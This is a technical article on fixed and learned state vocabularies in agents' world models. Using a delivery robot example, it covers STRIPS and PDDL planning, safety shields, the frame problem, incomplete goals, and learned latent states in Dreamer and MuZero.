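# Fixed and learned world-model vocabularies in agent design, and what each means for safety

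## World models, state variables and who chooses them

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions. In a chess program, it consists of the rules for how the pieces move. In a robot that plans a route, it includes a map and an estimate of how far each motion will carry the robot. The model describes the world with a set of variables, such as pieces and squares, or the robot's position and battery charge. This set is the model's vocabulary (many authors say "ontology"). A vocabulary is fixed if designers write it and the agent has no means of extending it. In a learned vocabulary, training produces the variables from data, usually as a vector of unnamed numbers.

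Researchers have tried both fixed and learned vocabularies. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace a path from the symbolic systems of 1956 to 1986, which struggled to scale, to modern systems with learned internal descriptions. They ask whether learned descriptions are the goal or only a scaffold for discovering explicit laws, and they lean towards the scaffold because people can inspect and revise a written law directly. The choice of vocabulary matters for safety because designers have to use some vocabulary to state goals and prohibitions, and because a planner can only compare futures that its variables distinguish.

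### The parts of a planning agent

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything outside it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, draw the line by control: whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. Their chapter sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It has five ingredients:

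- S, the set of states, where a state s describes the situation at one moment;
- A, the set of actions;
- p(s′ | s, a), the dynamics, which give the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R, the reward, a number that arrives after each action and stands for how well things are going;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

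The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy maps each state to an action. A planner starts from the current state, uses the dynamics to simulate several candidate sequences of actions, adds up the reward along each simulated run (a rollout), and selects the sequence with the highest total. The world model contributes only the predictions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, stress that a world model is not a controller and needs a planning or decision mechanism alongside it.

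A Markov state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In Sutton and Barto's smallest example, a single variable is enough. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, high or low. Searching on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and lowers it with probability 1 − α. Searching on a low charge leaves it low with probability β. With probability 1 − β the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state doesn't include where the cans are or who is standing in the way. It can leave these out because Sutton and Barto built the example that way. For real tasks, they write, the choice of representation is "at present more art than science".

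Often the agent cannot observe the state directly. A robot looking down a corridor may be unable to tell which corridor it is in, or who is behind the doors. To handle this partial observability, the formalism adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation o in each state. The agent must then work from its history of observations and actions. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for every state it might be in. Or it can use an encoder, a learned function that turns the history into a latent state z, the internal description that the learned dynamics then update. This latent state is not guaranteed to match the physical state.

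### What can be fixed and what can be learned

A designer makes separate decisions about the variables, the dynamics over them, and the goal. For the can-collecting robot, the variable is the charge, the dynamics are α and β, and the goal is the table of rewards. The designer could measure α and β in advance and enter them, or let the robot estimate them from experience. Either way, the vocabulary has one variable with two values, and experience will not add another.

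People use the phrase "learned world model" both for systems that learn parameter values and for systems that learn the variables. Poole and Mackworth (2023) distinguish the two in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, where they explain that learning can be as simple as tuning a fixed set of parameters or can include choosing the representation.

An agent's goal can also be separated from its world model. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, counts this among the main attractions of world models, because once an agent has learned how its environment behaves, a designer can change the reward and reuse the learned dynamics. The separation is limited when the designer writes the reward as a condition on the state, since the reward then depends on the state's variables and may become undefined if they are replaced. A reward that comes from outside, such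 as from a person pressing a button, does not depend on those variables.

Written variables work equally well with written or learned dynamics. In practice, learned variables are used with learned dynamics, because hardly anyone could write rules by hand for variables whose meaning nobody knows.

The form of the variables also affects how much a designer can express. Poole and Mackworth point out that thirty true-or-false variables distinguish 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion, so a short list of variables can describe many states. A relation such as *passed(student, course)* covers even more, because it applies to students the designer has never heard of. With raw sensor data, however, no designer can write a rule for each state, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible states.

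### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels from a mail room to the offices on one floor of a building. Its designer lists three variables: position, battery level, and whether the robot is carrying a parcel. With forty positions and five battery levels, there are 40 × 5 × 2 = 400 states. The robot can drive to a neighbouring position, pick up a parcel, put one down, or recharge. It receives a reward for each delivery and a small penalty for each minute.

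The three variables still need grounding, which is a link between them and the building. For example, the robot might use a switch under the tray to detect whether it is carrying a parcel. A procedure like this, which decides from observations whether a named proposition is true, is called a labelling function.

Two routes lead from the mail room to the far offices, and the floor on the shorter one is sometimes wet. The designer has no variable for wetness, so "halfway along the short route, battery at three, carrying a parcel" describes the robot on both dry and wet tiles. A model aliases two situations when it gives them the same description even though they differ in a way that matters.

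Poole and Mackworth argue in *Designing Agents* that every model leaves things out, and that some of the missing details may turn out to be crucial. Their example is a delivery robot whose model covers rooms, corridors, doors and obstacles but omits wheel slippage, the weight of parcels and the political situation in Canada. They add that a robot may not know how slippery the floor will be when it has to decide. Elsewhere in the book, they mention that a robot could learn how slipperiness depends on a floor's shininess, though its model would need to include something that tracks shininess.

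### The range of designs

Between a vocabulary that a designer wrote in full and one that nobody wrote lie several intermediate designs.

| Design | Source of the variables | Source of the dynamics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written variables, written rules | Designer | Designer | A planner for a coffee-and-mail robot, with hand-written conditions and effects for each action |
| Written variables, learned dynamics | Designer | Training | ROSAME, which learns from images when each action applies and what it changes |
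| Named vocabulary that grows | Software that proposes new named variables | Training | SkillWrapper, which builds a vocabulary for a robot's skills |
| Program from a language model | The program's data structures | The program's code | A Python function that takes a game board and a move and returns the next board |
| Learned latent state | Training | Training | Dreamer, which practises in its own imagined rollouts |
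| Only what predicts reward | Training on reward and related quantities | Training | MuZero, which uses its learned model for tree search |
| Language-model agent | No separate set; whatever the network encodes | No separate function | SWE-agent, in which a language model edits code to fix software bugs |

In the fully written design, the designer gives each action a precondition, which specifies when the agent can carry it out, and an effect, which specifies the resulting state. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, defines the two terms this way.

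Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, automate half that work. They give their system, an extension of ROSAME, the names of the true-or-false variables and of the actions, and it learns the actions' preconditions and effects from sequences of images. They also supply the first and last state of every sequence in symbols, partly to keep the learned description readable. They contrast this with Latplan, which learns its own true-or-false variables from pairs of images. Latplan's variables look like a symbolic planner's but have no names, so a symbolic format does not by itself make a model readable. A user has to supply a picture of the goal to pose a new problem, and the variables do not carry over to a different set of objects.

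A vocabulary of named variables can also grow. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no variables and adds one when the current set cannot explain why a skill worked on one occasion and failed on another, which is called predicate invention. In a code world model, a language model writes the variables and the dynamics together as a program. Nobody chose those variables in advance, but anyone who reads code can find them in the program.

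Dreamer and MuZero both learn a latent state, but they train it to retain different information. Dreamer's state must carry enough information to reconstruct the agent's observations and predict reward, while MuZero's only has to support predictions of reward, value and good moves. Kim (2026) defends the leaner approach in principle, arguing in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and drops what interferes, not simply when it keeps more.

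Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose the safe action. A state that is good enough for the task may therefore leave out information needed for safety. Hand-written vocabularies can also omit such variables, as the wet floor example shows, but a person can read the list and notice what is missing.

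Language-model agents sit at the far end. Oh calls their world models implicit because the network's internal representations may encode how the world behaves, but there is no separate dynamics function to run or query. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) dates the debate over whether every capable agent contains a world model to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. It credits Richens and colleagues with formalising the view that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must learn one. If that view is right, such an agent has a vocabulary of state variables even without an explicit world model, but its designers have no list of them.

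### Four yardsticks

Containment means limiting what an agent can plan to do by limiting what its world model can represent. One can compare two designs by giving both agents the same actions and a reward that an off-limits outcome would increase, then measuring how much more often each agent causes that outcome than random actions would.

A world model is interpretable to the extent that people can tell from it what situation it represents and what it predicts will happen next. To compare two designs, evaluators can show reviewers each model's internal state without the camera image and ask them about the scene and the forecast. The design that yields more correct answers is more interpretable.

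A specification is a goal or safety rule that designers state in terms of the model's variables. Specification transfer means carrying it to a new model, task or environment without changing its meaning. To test transfer, designers can write a rule once, retrain the model or move the robot to another building, and have outside observers count violations of the rule's original meaning.

Capability is how much an agent achieves over a range of tasks with a given amount of data and computation. Researchers can compare the capability of the two designs by giving them the same data and computation and scoring them on the same tasks, including some whose important features the designers did not foresee.

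An agent can score well on its training task even when its world model is poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, and TD-MPC2, another system that learns from reward, on three simple simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a two-jointed arm. Some agents earned high reward although their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and value and propose actions, and planned with its learned dynamics alone. Scores held up where the predictions had been accurate, but they dropped sharply for agents that had learned the pendulum and cart tasks from camera images, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor model.

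## Planning with variables written by the designer

The oldest way to build a planning agent is to write every variable and rule by hand. Later planners followed the pattern of STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which represented each world model as a collection of logical formulas (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). It searched for a sequence of operators that would turn the initial collection into one from which it could prove the goal. Most planners today read PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which still describes an action by its preconditions and effects.

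### From predicates to a plan

A predicate is a statement with blanks in it, such as *robot-at(x)*. Filling the blank with the name of a place gives a proposition that is true or false in any given state. Take one corner of the delivery robot's building, where the mail room, the hall and an office lie in a row, and suppose there is a single parcel and the battery never runs down. Four predicates are enough: *robot-at(x)*, *parcel-at(x)*, *on-tray*, and *next-to(x, y)*, which records the floor plan and never changes. In PDDL, the operator for picking up the parcel looks like this:

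```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?x) (parcel-at ?x))
  :effect       (and (on-tray) (not (parcel-at ?x))))
```

The blank *?x* can stand for any place, so one operator covers all three rooms. *Put-down* reverses the effects of picking something up. *Drive* requires the two places to be next to each other. It makes *robot-at* true of the new place and false of the old one.

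The robot can be in any of three places, and the parcel can be in any of the three or on the tray, which makes 12 states. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, the parcel is in the mail room, and the goal is *parcel-at(office)*. A breadth-first planner tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, dropping any plan that returns to a state it has already reached. It can't start with *pick-up*, because the robot and the parcel are in different rooms. If the robot drives to the office, it can only drive back to the hall, but driving to the mail room makes *pick-up* possible. The planner first reaches the goal after five actions: drive to the mail room, pick up, drive to the hall, drive to the office, put down. Anyone who can read the operators can check this plan on paper.

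Blind search soon becomes impractical. Twenty parcels, each on the tray or at one of forty positions, give more than 10³² arrangements. STRIPS therefore used means-ends analysis, which starts from the difference between the current state and the goal. If the goal is to have a parcel in the office and it is somewhere else, *put-down* can place it there. *Put-down* requires a loaded tray and a robot in the office, so these become the next goals.

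### Written variables with learned probabilities

These operators always succeed, and real ones don't. A factored Markov decision process keeps the written variables but gives each one a probability distribution over its next value. The distribution depends on the action and on the few variables that matter to it. For the full delivery robot, with forty positions, five battery levels and a tray that is loaded or empty, one reasonable factoring is:

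P(s′ | s, a) = P(position′ | position, battery, a) × P(battery′ | battery, carrying, a) × P(carrying′ | carrying, a)

Position depends on battery because a robot with a flat battery cannot move, and battery depends on carrying because a load drains it faster. An unfactored table for one action needs a probability for every pair of states, or 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. The factored tables for position, battery and carrying need 8,000, 50 and 4 entries. The robot can estimate each probability by counting. If it has driven 200 times with a parcel at battery level three and ended 50 of those drives at level two, it estimates the probability of that drop as 50/200 = 0.25.

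The saving depends on the assumption that, given the current state and the action, the variables change independently of one another. Suppose the robot hits something on 1% of drives, and each collision both stops it and knocks the parcel off. The factored model correctly learns a 1% chance of stopping and a 1% chance of losing the parcel, but it multiplies them, so it predicts both together once in 10,000 drives when the true rate is once in 100. Adding a variable for collisions would fix this.

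### Checking a rule over every state

When the list of states is finite, software can test a safety rule against all of them. Suppose the rule is that the robot must never have a flat battery away from its charger. The software first marks every state that breaks the rule, which is 39 positions × 2 tray conditions = 78 states. It then marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until a pass adds no new marks. The procedure must finish because the number of states is finite and every pass but the last marks at least one. In any state still unmarked, the robot has at least one action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state.

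A shield is a safety filter built this way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a rule and an abstraction, which is a coarse, finite model of everything the environment might do. The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. Their software combines the rule and the abstraction into a game in which the environment makes the worst move the abstraction allows.

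One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The software derived this limit by looking ahead, without the designers having to specify it.

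The shield can sit in front of the learning agent and offer it only safe actions, or sit behind it and replace any unsafe action it chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the rule could then be broken whatever the agent did next. In a simulated driving task, their unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

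Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent playing *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield used depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board. A shield with a short written vocabulary can therefore guard an agent that learns its own. But the researchers took the shield's values from the game simulator. A physical robot has no simulator to read them from, so it needs a labelling function for each variable, and that function can be wrong.

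The guarantee also fails when the abstraction is wrong. In the game, any behaviour outside the abstraction is a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments the abstraction describes. On the delivery robot's floor, a shield built from an abstraction without slips would let the robot drive over wet tiles. If the abstraction allowed a slip at any time, the shield would close the short route every day. Without a variable for wetness, no shield can close that route only on wet days. Newer work includes *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), on probabilistic guarantees, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on shields built from learned models.

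### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Writing correct rules is difficult even when the variables are right. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified one reason, which they named the frame problem. A logical description of what an action changes doesn't determine what stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out a change of colour during the move. The obvious fix is to add a statement for every pair of an action and a property it doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to nearly 100,000 statements.

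STRIPS avoids the problem by the convention that an operator changes only what its effects list. Expressing the same convention in logic took much longer. In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, so there is no way to express "things stay the same unless there is a reason for them to change". Researchers built logics that could express this, and in the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how these could lead to unintended conclusions. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey. A reasoner that only minimizes changes can conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the turkey survived, because that story has no more changes than the one in which the turkey dies.

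Raymond Reiter's solution to the frame problem, the successor state axiom, gives each variable one rule that lists everything that can change it. For the delivery robot, the tray is loaded after an action if the action was *pick-up*, or if the tray was already loaded and the action was not *put-down*. The number of rules then grows with the number of variables instead of with the number of variables times the number of actions. Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that this settles how to write the rules, but the agent must still compute everything that carries over at each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

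The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup comes out too. The delivery robot's operators avoid this problem because a parcel on the tray has no location of its own for *drive* to update.

General solutions exist for restricted kinds of theory. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, uses the example of a power plant where water flows into a vessel if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working. When someone turns on the pump, logic alone allows three simple outcomes: the water flows, the pump is broken, or the power supply is broken. McIlraith picks out the intended outcome by reading each rule as running from cause to effect. An automatic procedure then compiles the rules into successor state axioms, if no chain of causes loops back on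 itself.

The qualification problem concerns preconditions and is the one that matters most for a fixed vocabulary. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, and the list has no end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, logics with defaults help because a designer can add each new exception without rewriting the rule, though this leaves the deeper difficulty in place. McIlraith's procedure also handles qualifications, but only those that someone has already written as constraints. No formalism supplies an exception that nobody thought of. The wet floor in "Drive along the short route, unless the floor is wet" is such an exception, and the delivery robot's designer could not write it down without adding a new variable.

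These solutions assume that the designer has already chosen which variables to write. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why that choice matters by calling every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Flipping the switch then changes every particle in the universe, so the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged no longer holds. That assumption is reasonable only for sensible predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that fridgeons are easy to formalise, and that in practice designers choose a small set of variables much as statisticians do. The entry adds that its author knows of no systematic account of how to make that choice.

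### What a missing variable costs

For the delivery robot, the effect of leaving out a variable can be calculated in minutes. The short route takes 4 minutes and the long one takes 6. The floor on the short route is wet on 20% of days, and on a wet day a trip that way has a 50% chance of ending in a slip, which counts as 50 extra minutes. Always taking the short route therefore averages 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 9 minutes.

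| Model | Route chosen | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slips in its rules | Short every day | 4 | 9 |
| Learned slip frequency, no variable for wetness | Long every day | 6 | 6 |
| Variable for wetness, learned slip frequencies | Short when dry, long when wet | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The hand-written model does worst, and nothing in it indicates that it is wrong. A robot that learns frequencies records a slip on 10% of short trips, correctly values the short route at 9 minutes and avoids it. Its forecasts are accurate, but it still loses 1.6 minutes a trip compared with a robot that can tell wet days from dry ones. Learning the dynamics recovers most of the loss here, but only if the robot has tried the short route on a fair sample of days. Once it settles on the long route, it stops collecting evidence about the short one.

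A model can also predict average travel times accurately and still lead to avoidable accidents. If only 5% of days were wet, the short route would average 5.25 minutes, and a robot using the model without a wetness variable would take it every day. The forecast would be right and the route would be the best choice available under that model, but the robot would slip on one trip in forty. With the variable, it would average 4.1 minutes and never slip. The slips would also cluster on certain days, the sort of pattern that methods for discovering new variables are designed to detect.

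A variable is useful only if the robot can measure it accurately enough. In the earlier example with 20% wet days, the robot might have a sensor that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the wet floors. Even after a "dry" reading, the short route would then take about 6.8 minutes on average, so a planner that accounts for the misses always takes the long route and gains nothing from the sensor. A planner that trusts every reading averages 6.7 minutes, which is worse than having no variable for wetness at all. The sensor reduces the average travel time only if it misses fewer than about 35% of wet floors.

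### Bounds on the loss from merging states

Aliasing amounts to merging states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on how much this can cost. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose a model merges two states only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. An agent that plans optimally in the merged model and then acts in the real environment loses, from any starting state, at most

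2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy, where γ is the discount factor and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The merged model's dynamics are a weighted average over the states it lumps together, and the result holds for any choice of weights.

Both of the robot's flawed models fit this description. The one with learned frequencies weights dry and wet days 80 to 20, and the one without slips puts all its weight on dry days. A trip is a single decision, so γ is 0. The value of the short route differs by 25 minutes between wet and dry days, while the value of the long route is the same on both. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 50 minutes on a trip. The actual losses are smaller. The frequency model loses 2 minutes on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, and the model without slips loses an average of 23 minutes on a wet day.

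Over longer horizons the bound soon stops being informative. No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the highest total reward possible, so the bound is useful only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This requires Q-values within 0.05 of each other on a scale that runs to 10 when γ = 0.9, and within 0.005 on a scale that runs to 100 when γ = 0.99.

Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are similar, which is closer to what a designer can judge without solving the whole problem. That bound grows with the number of states. For a 400-state robot with γ = 0.9, it is informative only if the merged states' rewards and probabilities agree to within roughly 0.000014. These theorems justify dropping details that a designer has examined and found unimportant, but they don't help with a variable the designer never thought of, because its ε is unknown.

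### Goals that leave something out

When a planner's goal is a condition or a reward over the model's variables, omitting a variable limits the goal as well as the predictions. A reward function on position, battery and carrying can't penalise a scratched floor, because the model treats states that differ only in scratches as the same state. Adding a variable for scratches doesn't fix this unless the goal also uses it. Otherwise, the robot would foresee the damage and have no reason to avoid it.

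Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete goal does real harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. They assume that:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot cannot raise all of them indefinitely;
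- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot keeps improving its goal until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score better, so the state would not be final.

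The lowest value might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The robot will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever J attributes the designer picks and whatever optimisation method the robot uses. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete goal for which this loss is not guaranteed.

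Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the goal mentions only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so utility is about 14.1. Utility rises at first and falls later, so a short trial could make the goal look fine.

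The theorem concerns the goal and assumes that the robot finds every profitable trade. A planner with no variable for an attribute can't deliberately use it up, which makes that assumption less likely to hold. But the planner can still use the attribute up by accident. A robot that learns by trial and error that taking corners tightly saves time will scrape the walls whether or not it has a variable for them.

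One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain on its goal is then a real gain for the person. In research they review, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising a system for how far the world departs from what it would have been without the system, and Krakovna and colleagues compared several such penalties in small simulated worlds. But a planning agent has to compute the penalty from its model's own variables. If a delivery robot with a 400-state model leaves muddy tracks on a carpet, it ends in the same model state as one that doesn't, so the penalty is zero. The remedy therefore works only if the model's vocabulary is larger than the goal's. Even then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

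Alternatively, the person can keep revising the goal. If the robot may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The person can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute omitted from its goal only when that serves the goal. At each step, the goal should include the J attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, relative to the resources they use. Utility then rises as long as the world stays close to its state at the last update, so the person has to update the goal before the robot changes the world too much. Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state, but requires the assumptions of both. With a fixed vocabulary, the person can revise the goal using only variables that the designer included from the start.

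A designer can't list every variable that will matter, just as a contract can't cover every eventuality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that contracts work anyway because people interpret them using shared norms and institutions, and they propose research on AI systems that could do the same. A courier told only to be fast still steps around a child sitting in the corridor. For a robot to do so, its model would need some way to represent the child.

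## How an agent learns its own state representation

If the delivery robot's designer supplies a camera instead of a list of variables, training has to produce both the variables and the rules that connect them. The designer still influences the variables through the training objective, the error that training tries to reduce. The choice of objective affects which features of the world the latent state encodes, but no objective labels those features.

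### One training step

The encoder computes z = E(o) from an observation o, and the latent dynamics predict z′ by drawing it from a probability distribution, written z′ ~ f(z, a). A learned world model also has prediction heads, small networks that compute quantities such as the reward from z. Some designs include a decoder, a head that turns z back into an image.

Dreamer has a running memory h alongside z to keep track of things that are no longer in view. Oh contrasts this with a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose encoder worked from the current frame alone.

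The third version, DreamerV3, dates from 2023. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. The software draws a batch of recorded sequences from the agent's experience, with the images, actions and rewards.
2. At each moment in a sequence, the model computes h from the previous h, z and action. The dynamics use h to forecast z before the new image arrives.
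3. The encoder combines h with the new image to produce the actual z.
4. The heads use h and z to predict the image, the reward and whether the task continues.
5. The software adds up the errors and adjusts all of these networks slightly to reduce them.

The total error is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep. L_pred measures how badly the heads predicted the image, the reward and the end of the task. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the forecast of z and the encoder's z, but L_dyn trains the dynamics to forecast better, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to forecast. An encoder could make forecasting trivial by discarding almost all of its input, so Hafner and colleagues give L_rep a tenth of the weight of the other terms and ignore both L_dyn and L_rep once the gap is small.

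The agent then practises inside the model. Starting from latent states in the recorded sequences, one network (the actor) selects actions and the dynamics model predicts the states that follow for 16 steps, without using images. Another network (the critic) estimates future reward, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Outside training, DreamerV3's actor picks each action directly, while other systems, such as MuZero, search through imagined futures before every move. In both designs, the imagined futures leave out any feature that never entered the latent state.

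### What each objective keeps

Current systems train the latent state in three main ways, and many combine them. The table applies each to features the delivery robot's camera might pick up.

| Feature | Reconstructing the image | Predicting reward and value | Predicting the next latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper that fills the view and affects nothing | Keeps it | Can drop it | Tends to keep it if it is easy to predict |
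| Wet patch a few pixels wide that causes slips | Can drop it, because few pixels are at stake | Keeps it if slips cost reward during training | No guarantee |
| Large lamp that changes at random and shows which door is open | Keeps it | Keeps it | Can drop it, because it is unpredictable |
| Person whom the robot can brush past without losing time | Keeps them if they are large in the view | Can drop them | No guarantee |

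### Reconstructing the observations

A decoder forces the latent state to carry enough information to redraw the image, whether or not the task needs that information. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping DreamerV3's latent state, and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction error.

A weakness of reconstruction error is that it weights all pixels equally, so a small object adds little to it even when the object is important. Suppose a hazard covers 9 pixels of a 64 × 64 image. Under a squared-error loss, erasing the hazard adds as much error as shifting every pixel in the image by 3/64, or less than 5%, of the hazard's contrast with the floor. If the latent state has limited room, rendering the walls slightly better can reduce the loss more than keeping the hazard.

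*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. The target for a two-jointed arm was reduced to a third of its size, and a ball that the agent had to swing into a cup was reduced to a twelfth. The researchers also built a version of Dreamer without a decoder. It trains the latent state to match the encoder's summary of the image, with a penalty when two of the numbers carry the same information. This agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on the shrunken tasks and roughly matched it on standard ones. The researchers designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

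Two other Dreamer variants from March 2026 also drop the decoder. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains the model to predict the encoder's summary of the next image, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces reconstruction with a similar predictor.

The main Dreamer line still uses reconstruction, but in a separate stage from learning the dynamics. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, whose encoder first learned to compress video by filling in missing patches of each frame. They then froze the encoder and trained the dynamics model on its codes. The agent learned to obtain diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, entirely from recorded data and imagined rollouts.

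Two features of Dreamer 4 matter for attaching a rule to the latent state. Dreamer 4 freezes the encoder and the dynamics model while the policy is trained, so the latent variables keep their meaning during that phase, whereas DreamerV3 updates them all together. It also prevents information about the current task from directly influencing the predictions, so they depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal.

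### Predicting reward and value only

MuZero has heads that predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (here, the moves that a search would favour), but no decoder. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it by encoding a recorded position, running the dynamics forward for five recorded actions and correcting the three predictions at each step. They write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules of the games built in, so a model can support excellent planning without being required to represent the board.

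The theory behind this approach is the principle of value equivalence. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the Bellman operator gives the expected reward of one step plus the discounted v of the state that follows:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if both give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in the set. The Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value that the function assigns to the next state. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

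In the wet-floor example, trips on the short route average 9 minutes, and one in ten ends in a slip. A model in which every trip takes exactly 9 minutes and nobody slips is value equivalent for a function that counts minutes. A safety filter that searched this model's predictions for slips would approve every trip. If the designer adds a second function that counts slips, the model is no longer value equivalent, because it predicts no slips when the actual average is 0.1 per trip.

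Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains, but the shrinking is slow. For a delivery robot with 400 states and five actions, the possible transition tables fill a space of 399 × 400 × 5 = 798,000 dimensions. Under policies that cover all five actions, their bound allows the tables that agree on ten independent value functions to fill up to 780,000 of those dimensions. A model can therefore give the correct values for ten tasks and still mispredict what happens next in many different ways.

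Value equivalence also holds only for the policies it covers. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model could not accurately evaluate policies unlike the ones that had collected its data. The search worked partly because the policy network steered it towards moves where the model was more accurate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), purely value-based training does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy drifts. Safety questions often concern actions that an agent rarely takes, and such a model is least reliable for those actions.

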